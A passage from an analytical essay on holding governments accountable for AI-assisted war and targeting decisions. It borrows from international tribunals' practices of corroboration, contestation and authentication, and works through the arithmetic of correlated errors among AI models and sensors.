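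Logan credits three practices. The judges looked for corroboration, for instance by comparing survivors' accounts of the Srebrenica massacre with what investigators found in mass graves. They allowed contestability by letting defence experts challenge the DNA work in court. They relied on authentication when they accepted American satellite images because of who had supplied them, although the United States refused to discuss how it had obtained them.

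A government that used AI in deciding on war could similarly compare the output with other sources, have rival analysts or systems argue against it, and record where the training data came from. Officials would then answer for how they handled the output, without anyone needing to trace every calculation inside the model.

Logan probably overstates how much of the record would be lost. There would still be minutes of ministers' discussions of an AI forecast, and ordinary software can log which version ran, on what data and with what result. Language models now write out their reasoning in prose, although this text may omit what determined the answer. The only part AI removes is a reliable account of how the inputs led to the output.

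### A low bar for evidence and a high bar for guilt

The tribunal's judges followed a principle of free evaluation of evidence, under which no rule fixes in advance how much a given type of evidence is worth. Their Rule 89 let them admit any relevant evidence with probative value, meaning that it helped to prove something. IRMCT's *National rules of evidence*, a digest of rulings from the body that took over the tribunal's remaining work, confirms that they could accept material that a national court would have excluded. According to IRMCT's *Admissibility of evidence under Rule 89*, a party had to show some initial signs that its evidence was reliable, but not definite proof. IWPR's *Questionable Documents Could Work Fraud on the Court* explains the usual justification, which is that professional judges, unlike juries, should be able to tell good evidence from bad.

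Even when evidence was admitted, the prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In the case of the Bosnian Croat politician Dario Kordić, the only proof that he had been in a particular place at a particular time was a dead witness's unsworn statement. Nobody had cross-examined the witness, and the appeals judges excluded the statement, according to an ICTY summary. In the later case of Milan Martić, the appeals judges held that a written statement could be the sole basis for a conviction only if the accused had had a chance to cross-examine the witness, according to the IRMCT.

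An armed force that borrows from this system has to adopt its strict rules about what can decide a case along with its lenient rules about what evidence to admit. Intelligence staffs already consider almost anything, including rumours, intercepts and machine scores, so adopting the lenient rules would have little effect compared with adopting the strict ones. In Airwars's fictional strike, nobody had checked the machine translation of "launching soon", and a rule like the one in Kordić's case would have stopped the army from treating that message as decisive.

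Logan's evidence shows that the judges were satisfied, but it doesn't establish that they were right. In *Strengthening the Evaluation of Evidence in International Criminal Trials*, McDermott notes studies in which international tribunals' findings of fact seem to lack adequate support. The studies mostly attribute this to witnesses, whose memories fade and who may have been paid, but McDermott argues that the way judges evaluate evidence is also at fault. Courts are also still working out how to authenticate evidence. In *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC*, Quick (2026) complains that the International Criminal Court has modernised how it collects evidence faster than how it verifies it.

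### Describing a model from outside

Logan relies on a distinction from Ashley Deeks, one of the lawyers who wrote about using machine learning to forecast armed attacks. *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Deeks 2019) separates "decompositional" from "exogenous" explanations of an opaque model. A decompositional explanation is an attempt to show or reproduce the model's reasoning. Publishing the source code is the most obvious way to do this, but it seldom helps. Researchers can do better by building a simpler model that gives nearly the same answers. In one case they imitated a model of diabetes risk with a decision tree, which let them see how much weight the original model gave to factors such as cholesterol.

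An exogenous explanation describes the model from outside. It may cover the whole model, including what its makers intended, what data they trained it on and how it performed on new cases. Or it may cover one person's result, which an analyst tests by changing a fact about that person and running the model again. In Deeks's example, a program rates a convict as likely to reoffend, and the test is whether the rating would fall if the convict were ten years older or had one fewer arrest. An analyst could do the same with Christo's score of seven out of ten. If the score dropped to four without his three trips near a military base, the analyst would know to find out why he made them.

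Logan prefers outside description, especially of the whole model, and it is often more useful to someone deciding whether to trust an output. Selbst and Barocas point out in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that a model can be inscrutable, nonintuitive or both, and that these problems need different responses. A program might be easy to read and still depend on a pattern that makes no sense to anyone, such as that people who charge their phones at noon are more likely to be fighters. Inspecting the program would reveal the pattern, but testing it on new cases might show whether to believe it, which inspection would not.

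Deeks, however, argues that judges should demand explanations of algorithmic decisions and work out case by case what counts as a good one. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, likewise base rights to an explanation on the value of being able to contest decisions. Nobody can effectively dispute a score without some idea of what it is based on. Logan partly accepts this, warning that AI companies could use trade secrecy to limit challenges, much as the United States did by keeping its satellite methods secret.

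The defensible version of Logan's claim is therefore that accountability doesn't require a full view of a model's internals. It still requires substantial disclosure about data, tests and versions. An article in Responsible Statecraft calls for compulsory algorithmic disclosure for reviews after strikes, and for independent investigators with a binding right of access.

The comparison between DNA analysis and AI has a more serious weakness. Judges who didn't understand the DNA analysis could hear from scientists who did, and the defence could call its own. The developers of a large neural network may not know why it gave a particular answer, so their testimony wouldn't settle the matter. The system may also have changed by the time they testify, so an expert could vouch for a different version from the one that informed the decision. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2026),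 the researcher Klaudia Klonowska says that engineers constantly update the data and models in military systems, and that armed forces usually can't test the updated versions adequately.

### From the war room to the target list

Logan writes about the resort to force, but parts of the argument are easier to apply to targeting. A second sensor or a person on the ground can often check the physical facts behind a strike. Testers can also run a target-recognition program on thousands of images, while there have been too few wars to test a forecasting program on that many cases. An outside description of a targeting program can therefore contain much better evidence of how well it works than a description of a forecasting program can.

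The number of decisions makes scrutiny harder. The trial of Radislav Krstić, the general whom the tribunal convicted over Srebrenica, lasted more than a year. A cabinet might argue for several days about a war, but an army that strikes 1,000 targets in a day can't argue about each one. It would have to challenge the data, rules and thresholds ahead of time and save individual argument for doubtful or especially dangerous cases. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, fears that faster targeting will make human judgement procedural rather than reflective. The practices borrowed from trials could become procedural too, since an officer can tick a box marked "corroborated" without weighing the evidence.

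The audience is different too. Erskine and Miller note that other governments and a state's own citizens expect the state to justify going to war. Hardly anyone expects a public justification for a single strike unless it goes as badly wrong as the one in Minab. Corroboration, challenge and authentication could still make a strike more accurate, but they count as accountability only if someone outside the unit is entitled to ask about the strike.

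### What a courtroom has and a headquarters lacks

American lawyers had a version of this argument in 2013, when some politicians proposed a "drone court" to approve the killing of suspected terrorists in advance. The debate was about a small number of planned strikes, which should be the easiest to put before a judge.

In his speech *A "Drone Court"*, Jeh Johnson (2013), who had recently been the Pentagon's top lawyer, was sceptical of such a court. He said that judges are used to settled facts, "a picture that has already been painted", but he had seen the feasibility of capturing someone change several times in one night. Judges would also hear only the government's side, and they couldn't take the decision back. Pearlstein (2013) contrasts this with detention, where releasing the prisoner can largely remedy a mistake.

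The law professor Stephen Vladeck was more worried that nobody would argue the other side. A judge who issues a search warrant also hears only one side, but the suspect can usually challenge the search later. Vladeck (2013), in *Drones and the War on Terror*, told Congress that a drone court's whole purpose would be to make those later challenges unnecessary. He also argued that judges who feared a refusal might cost lives would approve strikes they had doubts about, and that their approval would make those strikes look more legitimate. He was talking about independent federal judges, and a staff officer whose own side is fighting the war would presumably feel the same pressure more strongly.

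Doubt also has different consequences in a trial than in a decision to use force. When the prosecution fails to prove its case, the court acquits, as the system intends. A government that holds back because it is unsure may be attacked the next day. Targeting law has a rule somewhat like acquittal, which presumes that a person is a civilian when their status is in doubt, but the attacker applies that rule to its own attack.

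Neal Katyal, a former government lawyer, doubted that judges could handle such rapidly developing questions and wanted a court within the executive branch instead. The blog emptywheel (2013) ridiculed his doubts, pointing out that federal judges had already presided over prominent national security cases. But even the people suing the government hadn't asked judges to supervise strikes as they happened, according to the ACLU's *In Targeted Killing Speech, Holder Mischaracterizes Debate Over Judicial Review*.

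Johnson and Vladeck nearly agreed on which questions suit a judge. Johnson thought a court could plausibly decide only whether the person was a senior leader of al-Qaeda who was plotting to kill Americans. Vladeck agreed that judges could decide whether someone belonged to the enemy, as they had done for prisoners at Guantánamo. It would be much easier to judge after a strike whether a threat was imminent and whether capture was possible. Court-like scrutiny before a strike therefore seems realistic for stable facts about a target that planners have known about for weeks, such as whether a building is still a barracks, but much less so for a convoy that is about to leave.

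### The doubts that remain

Suppose an AI system forecasts that a rival will invade within a week. Corroborating evidence can reduce doubt about the world, for example by confirming that fuel trucks have reached the border. Authentication can show that the satellite images are recent and genuine, and can reduce doubt about the decision by establishing which version of the model analysed them. An analyst who argues against the forecast may reveal a check that nobody has made or an assumption that nobody has defended.

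All of this helps with unresolved uncertainty, but if the rival leader hasn't decided whether to invade, the doubt will remain, and the sceptic can at most get officials to admit it. Logan describes the tribunal's judges as working under irresolvable uncertainty, but their questions were about the past and had definite answers. Each body in a mass grave belonged to a particular person, even if nobody could identify it. The tribunal's experience is therefore a better guide to facts that are hard to discover than to choices nobody has made yet.

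Following these procedures could also make officials too confident. In *Knowing with algorithms*, Klonowska argues that people in the military build certainty from accuracy rates, verification procedures and their own judgement. A completed checklist may make a commander feel surer without making the target any more likely to be military.

### Judging before and judging afterwards

Logan's analogy fits much better if the judge represents a later inquiry rather than the political leader. If the leader is the judge, an AI forecast is technical evidence, like a DNA match, and all the differences between a court and a headquarters weaken the comparison. A later inquiry would judge the leader's reliance on the forecast. Like a court, it would look at the past, and it could take its time and hear from both sides. Vladeck proposed a similar review of drone strikes, through suits for damages in an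 ordinary court. Relatives would represent the dead, and lawyers with security clearance would examine the secret evidence.

The tribunal's judges could rely on tools they didn't understand partly because they published long judgments that set out what they had relied on and why, and appeals judges could overturn those judgments. The tribunal is a good precedent for using opaque tools, but a leader who relied on an opaque forecast would owe a similar account of their reasons.

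In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court neither banned targeted killings nor approved them in general, but required checks before and after an attack. JURIST's *Israel high court rules some targeted killings legal* (2006) lists well-founded information first among the court's four conditions. Another condition applies after the attack, and the state may have to consider compensating innocent civilians, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israeli Supreme Court Approves Restricted Targeted Killings*.

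A defender of Logan could reply that these practices already work outside courtrooms. Logan's example is the attribution of cyber-attacks. Investigators can't expect to find a document that proves who ordered an attack, so they combine several kinds of evidence and let other experts dispute the result. Governments then name a culprit without complete certainty or a neutral judge, sometimes while the hostile activity continues. If this is a reasonable way to accuse a state, the lack of a courtroom doesn't defeat Logan's proposal.

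The example helps, but attribution still concerns something that has already happened. A government can often take weeks over attribution, and it can respond with sanctions it can later lift. If it responds with force, the *Oil Platforms* judgment suggests a court would demand strong proof.

Many of the objections to Logan's analogy apply equally to explainable AI. Even if a model were perfectly transparent, the target would still have no lawyer and the commander would have no more time. Ministers can't fully explain their own thinking either. Citing work by Peters, Logan also warns that treating AI as impossible to understand gives its developers an excuse.

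The prospect of a later review can improve decisions. Deeks expects that if judges demand explanations from government agencies that use algorithms, agency heads will start insisting on explanations in advance, in anticipation of lawsuits. A defence ministry that expected a serious inquiry would have a similar reason to preserve the data and the version of the model it used, and to record who objected.

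## Corroboration: when a second source adds knowledge

An official who expects an inquiry will want the file to show that a second source agreed with the first. That agreement can be strong evidence or none, depending on whether the two sources could have made the same mistake.

### Multiplying the odds

In the district described earlier, 20 of 1,000 people are fighters, and a classifier flags 19 of them along with 49 civilians. The odds that a flagged person is a fighter are 19 to 49, or a 28 per cent chance. Suppose a second system, which also flags 95 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of civilians, examines the same 68 people.

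The strength of this new evidence is its likelihood ratio: the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A flag from the second system has a probability of 0.95 for a fighter and 0.05 for a civilian, so its likelihood ratio is 19. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new ones:

(19 to 49) × 19 = 361 to 49

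The chance that a person flagged twice is a fighter is therefore 361 out of 410, or 88 per cent. Counting people gives the same answer, because the second system flags about 18 of the 19 fighters but only two or three of the 49 civilians.

This multiplication works only if the systems' errors are independent, meaning that the second system is no more likely to wrongly flag a civilian whom the first wrongly flagged than any other civilian. If the second system copies the first, it flags the same 68 people. A second flag is then certain for the fighters and civilians among them, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance that a flagged person is a fighter stays at 28 per cent.

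Many real sources fall somewhere in between. Suppose the second system copies the first half the time and judges independently otherwise. Someone the first system has flagged then gets a second flag with these probabilities:

- Fighter: 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.95) = 0.975
- Civilian: 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.05) = 0.525

The likelihood ratio is 0.975 divided by 0.525, or about 1.9. On average, 18.5 fighters and 25.7 civilians receive flags from both systems, so about 42 per cent of the people flagged twice are fighters.

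Statisticians describe this kind of dependence with a correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If both have error rate p and their errors have correlation r, the answer is p² + r × p(1 − p). With p at 5 per cent and the same correlation for missed fighters, the district looks like this:

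| Correlation of errors | Fighters flagged by both | Civilians flagged by both | Share of double flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.1 | 2.5 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 18.1 | 7.1 | 72% |
| 0.25 | 18.3 | 14.1 | 56% |
| 0.5 (copies half the time) | 18.5 | 25.7 | 42% |
| 1 (always copies) | 19 | 49 | 28% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the number of civilians whom both systems flag. A tester who examined each system separately would miss this, because each system has the same accuracy in every row. Testers have to run both systems on the same cases to detect it.

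The same arithmetic applies when the second source disagrees. If an independent second system fails to flag someone, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 divided by 0.95, or 1/19. The odds fall from 19:49 back to 1:49, their value before either system examined the person. A staff that records only the sources that agreed loses this information. If ten independent systems examined one civilian, the chance that at least one would flag that person is 40 per cent, so an officer who keeps consulting more systems will often find support for a mistake.

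### Graves, witnesses and photographs

Sources are most likely to err independently when different things would make them wrong. For example, in their 2001 judgment in General Krstić's trial over the Srebrenica massacre, the Yugoslavia tribunal's judges compared survivors' accounts of the executions with shell casings and traces of explosives and human tissue at the execution sites. They also had aerial reconnaissance photographs from 1995 and expert analysis of the mass graves.

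A survivor might misremember or lie, but that would not explain shell casings found in a field. An expert might misdate a grave, but the wrong date would be unlikely to fall in the week a survivor named, when a photograph also showed freshly dug earth. More precise agreement is stronger evidence. Finding a grave in the exact field a witness described adds more than finding one somewhere in a valley when the witness named only the valley, because a false story would rarely match so closely.

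This evidence was much stronger on what had happened than on what Krstić had intended. In 2004 the appeals judges accepted that the massacre was genocide but found that the evidence did not prove he shared the genocidal intent. They convicted him of aiding and abetting genocide instead and cut his sentence from 46 years to 35.

### Two kinds of sensor

American nuclear early warning has a procedure based on the same idea. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. The instruction relies on "dual phenomenology", detecting an attack with two physically different kinds of sensor. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, and radars detect radio echoes from the missile.

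Different kinds of sensors seldom make mistakes for the same reason. In 1960 a radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after receiving echoes from the moon, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In October 1979 a radar in Oregon misidentified an object from space as a submarine-launched missile, according to a later Archive release. Neither the moon nor falling debris looks like a mass launch to an infrared satellite.

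The best-known American false alarms came from the computers that processed sensor data. On 9 November 1979, NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulation somehow entered the live warning display, and the same attack appeared on screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's command centre. All three headquarters were looking at the output of one faulty system. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard.

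As a further check, NORAD bypassed the display and contacted the radar sites, which weren't detecting an attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that satellite data had not confirmed an attack after six minutes either.

In June 1980 a failing computer chip apparently corrupted the routine messages that NORAD sent to other headquarters. These normally reported "000" missiles, but some zeros were replaced with twos, so the messages reported 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Commanders called off further action because the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual.

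*False Missile Alert* (1980), a U.S. Department of Defense memorandum to President Carter, reported that the 3 June incident lasted about 30 minutes. Engineers then changed the program to recognise the fault, but the change did not immediately catch a similar error three days later. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, states that NORAD later built a separate site for testing software and improved error checking on outgoing messages. The check against the sensors had worked without anyone knowing what was wrong with the computer.

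The duty officer had less corroborating evidence in the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more because sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered its infrared sensors. Ground radar was the obvious further check, but it could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon several minutes later. The officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm before that check was possible, and the radars then detected nothing. He later said he had doubted the new system and thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles.

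Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles was also a judgement of likelihood. A faulty satellite could easily report five launches, while an American government starting a nuclear war would have had little reason to launch so few. But this reasoning relied on a belief about American plans, and it would have misled him if those plans had included a small opening strike. A radar's failure to detect a missile doesn't depend on such a belief.

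That failure is strong evidence only if the radar would have detected a real attack. Under the 2011 instruction, a sensor system is rated "green" if it covers at least 75 per cent of the threatened area. If an attack were equally likely to come from anywhere in that area, a system with 75 per cent coverage could miss a quarter of attacks even if it detected every attack in the area it covered. Detecting nothing would then reduce the odds of an attack by a factor of only four.

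A second sensor can also detect a real event that is not an attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive discusses, points out that a Soviet missile test could have coincided with one of the false alarms. Infrared satellites and radar would both have correctly detected the missile, but officers might have taken the test as proof that the attack on their screens was real.

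### Curveball

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by contrast, much of the intelligence on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one person. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence that he had worked on them. The Germans passed his account to the American Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports based on it. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the United Nations Security Council that four sources had described the laboratories.

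An American commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb investigated the intelligence failure and concluded in 2005 that the assessment had rested almost entirely on Curveball. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified one of the other three sources as a fabricator. In 2011 Curveball admitted inventing the story.

Treating repeated reports from one source as separate evidence can reverse a conclusion. Suppose analysts begin with a 10 per cent belief that the laboratories exist, or odds of 1 to 9, and give a report from such a defector a likelihood ratio of 3. One report raises the probability to 25 per cent. If they treat four reports from the same man as independent, they multiply the odds by 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), which raises the probability to 90 per cent.

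Satellite images provided an independent check on Curveball's account, and they conflicted with it. They showed a wall blocking the route that trucks would have had to take at a site he had described. Analysts explained the wall as an Iraqi attempt to deceive them. They may have had reasons to suspect deception, but if they would have taken either an open road or a wall as support for the story, the images could not have counted against it. A check is useful only if someone has decided beforehand which result would weaken the claim.

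### Models that fail together

A headquarters could get second opinions on a report or image within seconds by showing it to ten AI models from different companies. Since 2025 researchers have repeatedly measured how often such models make the same mistakes, mostly on civilian tasks such as examinations and forecasting questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same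 wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such overlap into an effective number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. For k models with an average error correlation of r, the effective number of votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)r). With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this gives about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6.

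When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. If they had been independent, they would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time when unanimous. Some of this shortfall may come from ambiguous sentences, since the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people. But when Kohli allowed for the difficulty of each item, difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's overall accuracy and what independent voting would achieve.

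Comparing models two at a time can also understate how often they all fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. The correlations between pairs predicted that every model would fail on about 2.3 per cent of the problems, but they all failed on 5.2 per cent, which was only 17 problems, so the exact figure is uncertain. A ministry that approved its systems by comparing pairs could therefore underestimate how often all of them would fail together.

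Buying models from different developers seems to help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues tested fifteen models by reading their internal activity as the models judged true and false statements. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. In another version, that share rose slightly. This follows from the formula, because joint mistakes also depend on how often each model errs alone. Replacing a poor model with a more accurate one may therefore help more than replacing it with one from a different developer.

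All these measurements need known right answers, which armies often lack. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution. An analyst could ask two models whether a convoy is carrying weapons and, separately, whether it is carrying none. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, even if nobody knows what the trucks contain. In the researchers' tests, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. This kind of check could establish that at least 11 per cent were false without anyone supplying the right answers. It cannot find a shared mistake if neither model contradicts itself.

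Voting isn't much of a remedy either. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of all fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so on about 14 per cent of questions the majority vote missed a correct answer that some model had given. A headquarters might therefore learn more by finding out why one model disagrees than by counting how many agree.

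### One image, many programs

Programs can make the same errors because they share training data, but also because they examine the same inadequate evidence. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten very different programs to classify land in one image of farmland. All ten got the same 1,156 pixels wrong. In one run, confusion between two types of land cover accounted for 83 per cent of the wrong answers on the pixels that every program missed. The two types reflected light too similarly for any of the programs to separate them.

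An eleventh program would probably have made the same mistake, but someone walking into the field might not have. Similarly, in targeting, ten programs might all classify a long, dark object in a farmer's hands as a rifle. If the image doesn't show whether it is a rifle or a tool, their agreement shows only that the object looks like a rifle from above.

Models may even agree on an answer that the image doesn't support. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) documents cases in which three separately trained models confidently gave the same wrong answer to a question about an image while making little use of the relevant part of the image. The models also draw on what they learned in training, so they can share an expectation about what such an image should contain.

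AI models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting political events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, including geopolitical ones. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. The models were also older than those now in use. But all three tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen, so a government that consulted them about an invasion could have received the same exaggerated warning three times.

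### Displays that hide a common origin

Even very different systems are no longer independent if they use one another's output. Military software increasingly combines sensor data, databases and written reports into one picture, and a symbol on the map may come with a list of supporting items. A commander who sees five items may assume they come from five separate sources, when some may be derived from others.

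Suppose that in Airwars's fictional strike the machine translation of "launching soon" enters an intelligence database. An analyst quotes it in a note, a language model summarises the note for a briefing, and another model uses the briefing to draft a target file. Five documents now contain the claim, but all of them depend on a translation that nobody has checked. The words "machine translation, unverified" may also be missing from one of the summaries. An outdated label can spread through files in the same way, which is one possible explanation for the strike in Minab.

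Missile-warning engineers faced a simple version of this problem long ago. The network sends each report by a fast route and by a slower, more durable one, so the receiving centre gets the same report twice. As Hayes explains, the centre's software deletes the second copy before anyone processes it as a new event. Recognising duplicates is fairly easy with standard messages but much harder with prose, because a language model's summary may share hardly any words with the original. To do the same with prose, each item would have to carry a record of its origin, and the display would have to count origins instead of documents.

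A second sensor can also lose its independence when results from the first shape what people expect to see. If a drone crew knows that software has given a man a high score, they may see weapons in crates that they would otherwise have ignored. Something similar seems to have happened before the American strike in Kabul in August 2021, when crews following an aid worker's car mistook ordinary errands for preparations for an attack. One simple safeguard is to show the footage to another analyst who doesn't know the score or what the crew suspects.

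Fusion is useful because nobody could watch all the data sources behind a system like Maven. But the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest that a fused display should preserve access to its sources. Officers avoided the error because they could still contact the radar sites and look at the sensor data directly. Checking the same fused picture on three screens would not have helped them.

### Intentions

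Corroboration works best on facts that leave different kinds of evidence, but an adversary's intentions may leave none that is decisive. Suppose a rival has massed troops at a border, and analysts think an attack and a bluff are equally likely. Satellite images, intercepted orders and an agent's report all confirm the build-up. But a government that is bluffing will also move troops to make its threat believable. Because the build-up is about as likely under either explanation, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and even ten confirmations of it would barely change the odds of an attack.

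Evidence is more useful when a bluffer would have little reason to create it. For example, a government has more reason to move perishable blood supplies to the front if it expects casualties. Deeks and colleagues cite a study that used machine learning to find changes in authoritarian governments' news coverage before armed conflicts. Such changes might show that a government is preparing its public for war, but a government that knew about this signal could also change its coverage to make a bluff more convincing.

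If the leader hasn't decided yet, none of this settles the matter, but more evidence about the troops can still improve an estimate of what the leader can do.

### The cost of waiting

Checking a second source also takes time, and the value of waiting depends on how good the first source was. Suppose that a third of the people the first classifier flagged leave the district before an independent second system can check them. An immediate strike on all 68 would kill 19 fighters and 49 civilians. If the force waited, it could correctly identify about 12 fighters and would mistake fewer than two civilians for fighters. Seven more fighters would escape than in an immediate strike, but about 47 civilians would be spared.

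Near the front line, where half the population are fighters, the first system flags 475 fighters and 25 civilians. The same delay would spare about 24 civilians but let about 174 more fighters escape. A commander there would have a stronger argument for not waiting, but would still have a legal duty to make every feasible check.

Nuclear warning leaves much less time for corroboration. According to the National Security Archive, Cold War satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack, while the main early-warning radars gave about 15. Waiting for radar confirmation could use up 10 to 15 minutes, as much as half the time available. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast might leave only a few minutes in total.

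The American instruction deals with this by setting different standards for different users. Warning of an attack on North America must be unambiguous. For shorter-range missiles aimed at forces abroad, commanders accept more false reports in return for speed, a policy known as "assured" warning. Much of this faster warning is used to get troops under cover, and a false alarm then does little harm. But the same system also supports attacks, and attacking on an unconfirmed report could kill people who had launched nothing.

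Governments can take precautions while they wait, as the bomber crews did in June 1980 when they started their engines. Precautions can be dangerous too, because an adversary may see them. When journalists asked the Pentagon at the time whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and begin their own, an official would not rule it out. If that had happened, American sensors might have detected real Soviet preparations, and American officers could have mistaken them for confirmation of the original false alarm.

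## Authentication: where information came from and whether it is still true

Two sources can corroborate each other only if both are authentic. The Yugoslavia tribunal faced this issue when it tried Zdravko Tolimir, the Bosnian Serb general who had been Ratko Mladić's assistant for security and intelligence. Prosecutors relied on the American aerial photographs of the Srebrenica area, which the United States had supplied on condition that nobody discuss in court how it had made them. The defence objected that nobody could prove the photographs were genuine without this information.

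The judges admitted the photographs anyway. As Logan reads the case, they treated them as self-authenticating, much as a court accepts a certified document with an official seal. The defence then had to show that something was wrong with the photographs, which was hard without knowing how the Americans had made them.

But the judges could rely on more than trust in the supplier. *Aerial and Satellite Images*, part of the Leiden Guidelines on how international courts handle digital evidence, notes that expert reports identified the places and people in the pictures. In the related trial of Vujadin Popović, someone had erased dates from some photographs and marked them with a coloured pen, but the judges still gave them weight because of the extensive expert evidence. The photographs had also helped investigators find hidden graves, which forged photographs could hardly have done. A headquarters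 can seldom get such strong confirmation before a strike.

Even genuine photographs can mislead if the collection is selective. *Tolimir's War of Images*, a SENSE Center court report from May 2010, says that Tolimir asked for pictures of a column of about 15,000 soldiers and civilians who had left Srebrenica through the woods. He believed they would show that many of the men had died in combat rather than in executions. The chief investigator, Jean-René Ruez, replied that nobody had asked the Americans for pictures of the fighting. Governments that hold evidence can also be selective about what they share. *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare* (Wells, 2025) recounts that NATO governments withheld evidence against the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević while they still hoped he would help to reach a peace settlement.

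The Special Tribunal for Lebanon tried suspects in the 2005 killing of the former prime minister Rafik Hariri. Defence lawyers there wanted to question two Lebanese politicians using two other apparently American records, which they had found on WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. The records seemed to be diplomatic cables about meetings with the American ambassador. One politician knew nothing of the meeting in question, and the other denied what the cable attributed to him. The tribunal's *Decision on the Admissibility of Documents Published on the WikiLeaks Website* (2015) adopts the Yugoslavia tribunal's test of authenticity, which is whether a document is "what it professes to be in origin and authorship". The judges refused to admit the cables, as Lobo Fernández explains in *Decision of the Special Tribunal for Lebanon on the admissibility in trial*.

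The two tribunals had identical rules on this point. An important difference was that the American government vouched for the photographs, whereas the State Department had never acknowledged the cables, as the prosecution pointed out. Giving weight to a government's backing makes some sense, because the government can be embarrassed if the record turns out to be false. But it also gives the government a large say in which of its records a court can use.

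### Origin, integrity and currency

The judges in the Lebanon case pointed out that even an authentic cable would not have settled much, because it would still have been one diplomat's account of a meeting against a politician's sworn denial.

A record's origin is who or what produced it. Its integrity is whether it has stayed unaltered since then, and its currency is whether the situation it describes is still the same when someone relies on it. A record can pass any one of these tests and fail another, and a record that passes all three may still have been wrong from the start.

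Timing was the main weakness of the satellite evidence against Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia leader tried by the International Criminal Court. Lars Bromley, a United Nations satellite analyst, compared images of the same places from 2002 and 2003 to look for destroyed houses. Some pairs of images were taken 11 months apart because Bromley could use only what satellites had already collected. According to International Justice Monitor (2016), Bromley conceded in court that some of the conclusions were "speculative". The judges later found that images taken more than a month after an attack were "of limited use" in showing what the attack had destroyed. This problem would exist even if the satellite was reliable and nobody had tampered with the images.

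Two pictures can date a change only to the period between them. If they were taken 11 months apart, a house missing from the second could have burned in the attack under investigation, in a later attack or in an accidental fire. According to testimony at the ICTY, investigators of the Srebrenica killings asked the United States for images of an execution and burial site at Kozluk and used them to date the disturbance of the ground.

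Databases of targets go out of date in the same way. If 3 per cent of the buildings in a database change use each year and nobody rechecks them, about 26 per cent of the entries (1 − 0.97¹⁰) will be wrong after ten years, assuming no building changes back. Every entry may still have a known author and be unaltered since that author wrote it. The record of the school in Minab seems to have been wrong in this way.

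Officers need to know when someone last observed the building, but many databases show when someone last edited the entry. An analyst who corrects a spelling mistake in 2026 can therefore make an observation from 2014 look new. A "verified" label can be just as misleading if it only means that software has confirmed who wrote the entry.

### Documents and laboratory results

International courts generally treat digital evidence as either documentary or forensic. A court takes documentary evidence, such as an email or an ordinary satellite picture, as a record of what it shows, though the parties may dispute its accuracy. Forensic evidence is the product of analysis, such as a DNA match or a voice recording that an engineer has enhanced. Whoever offers it has to defend the analysis, usually by calling an expert.

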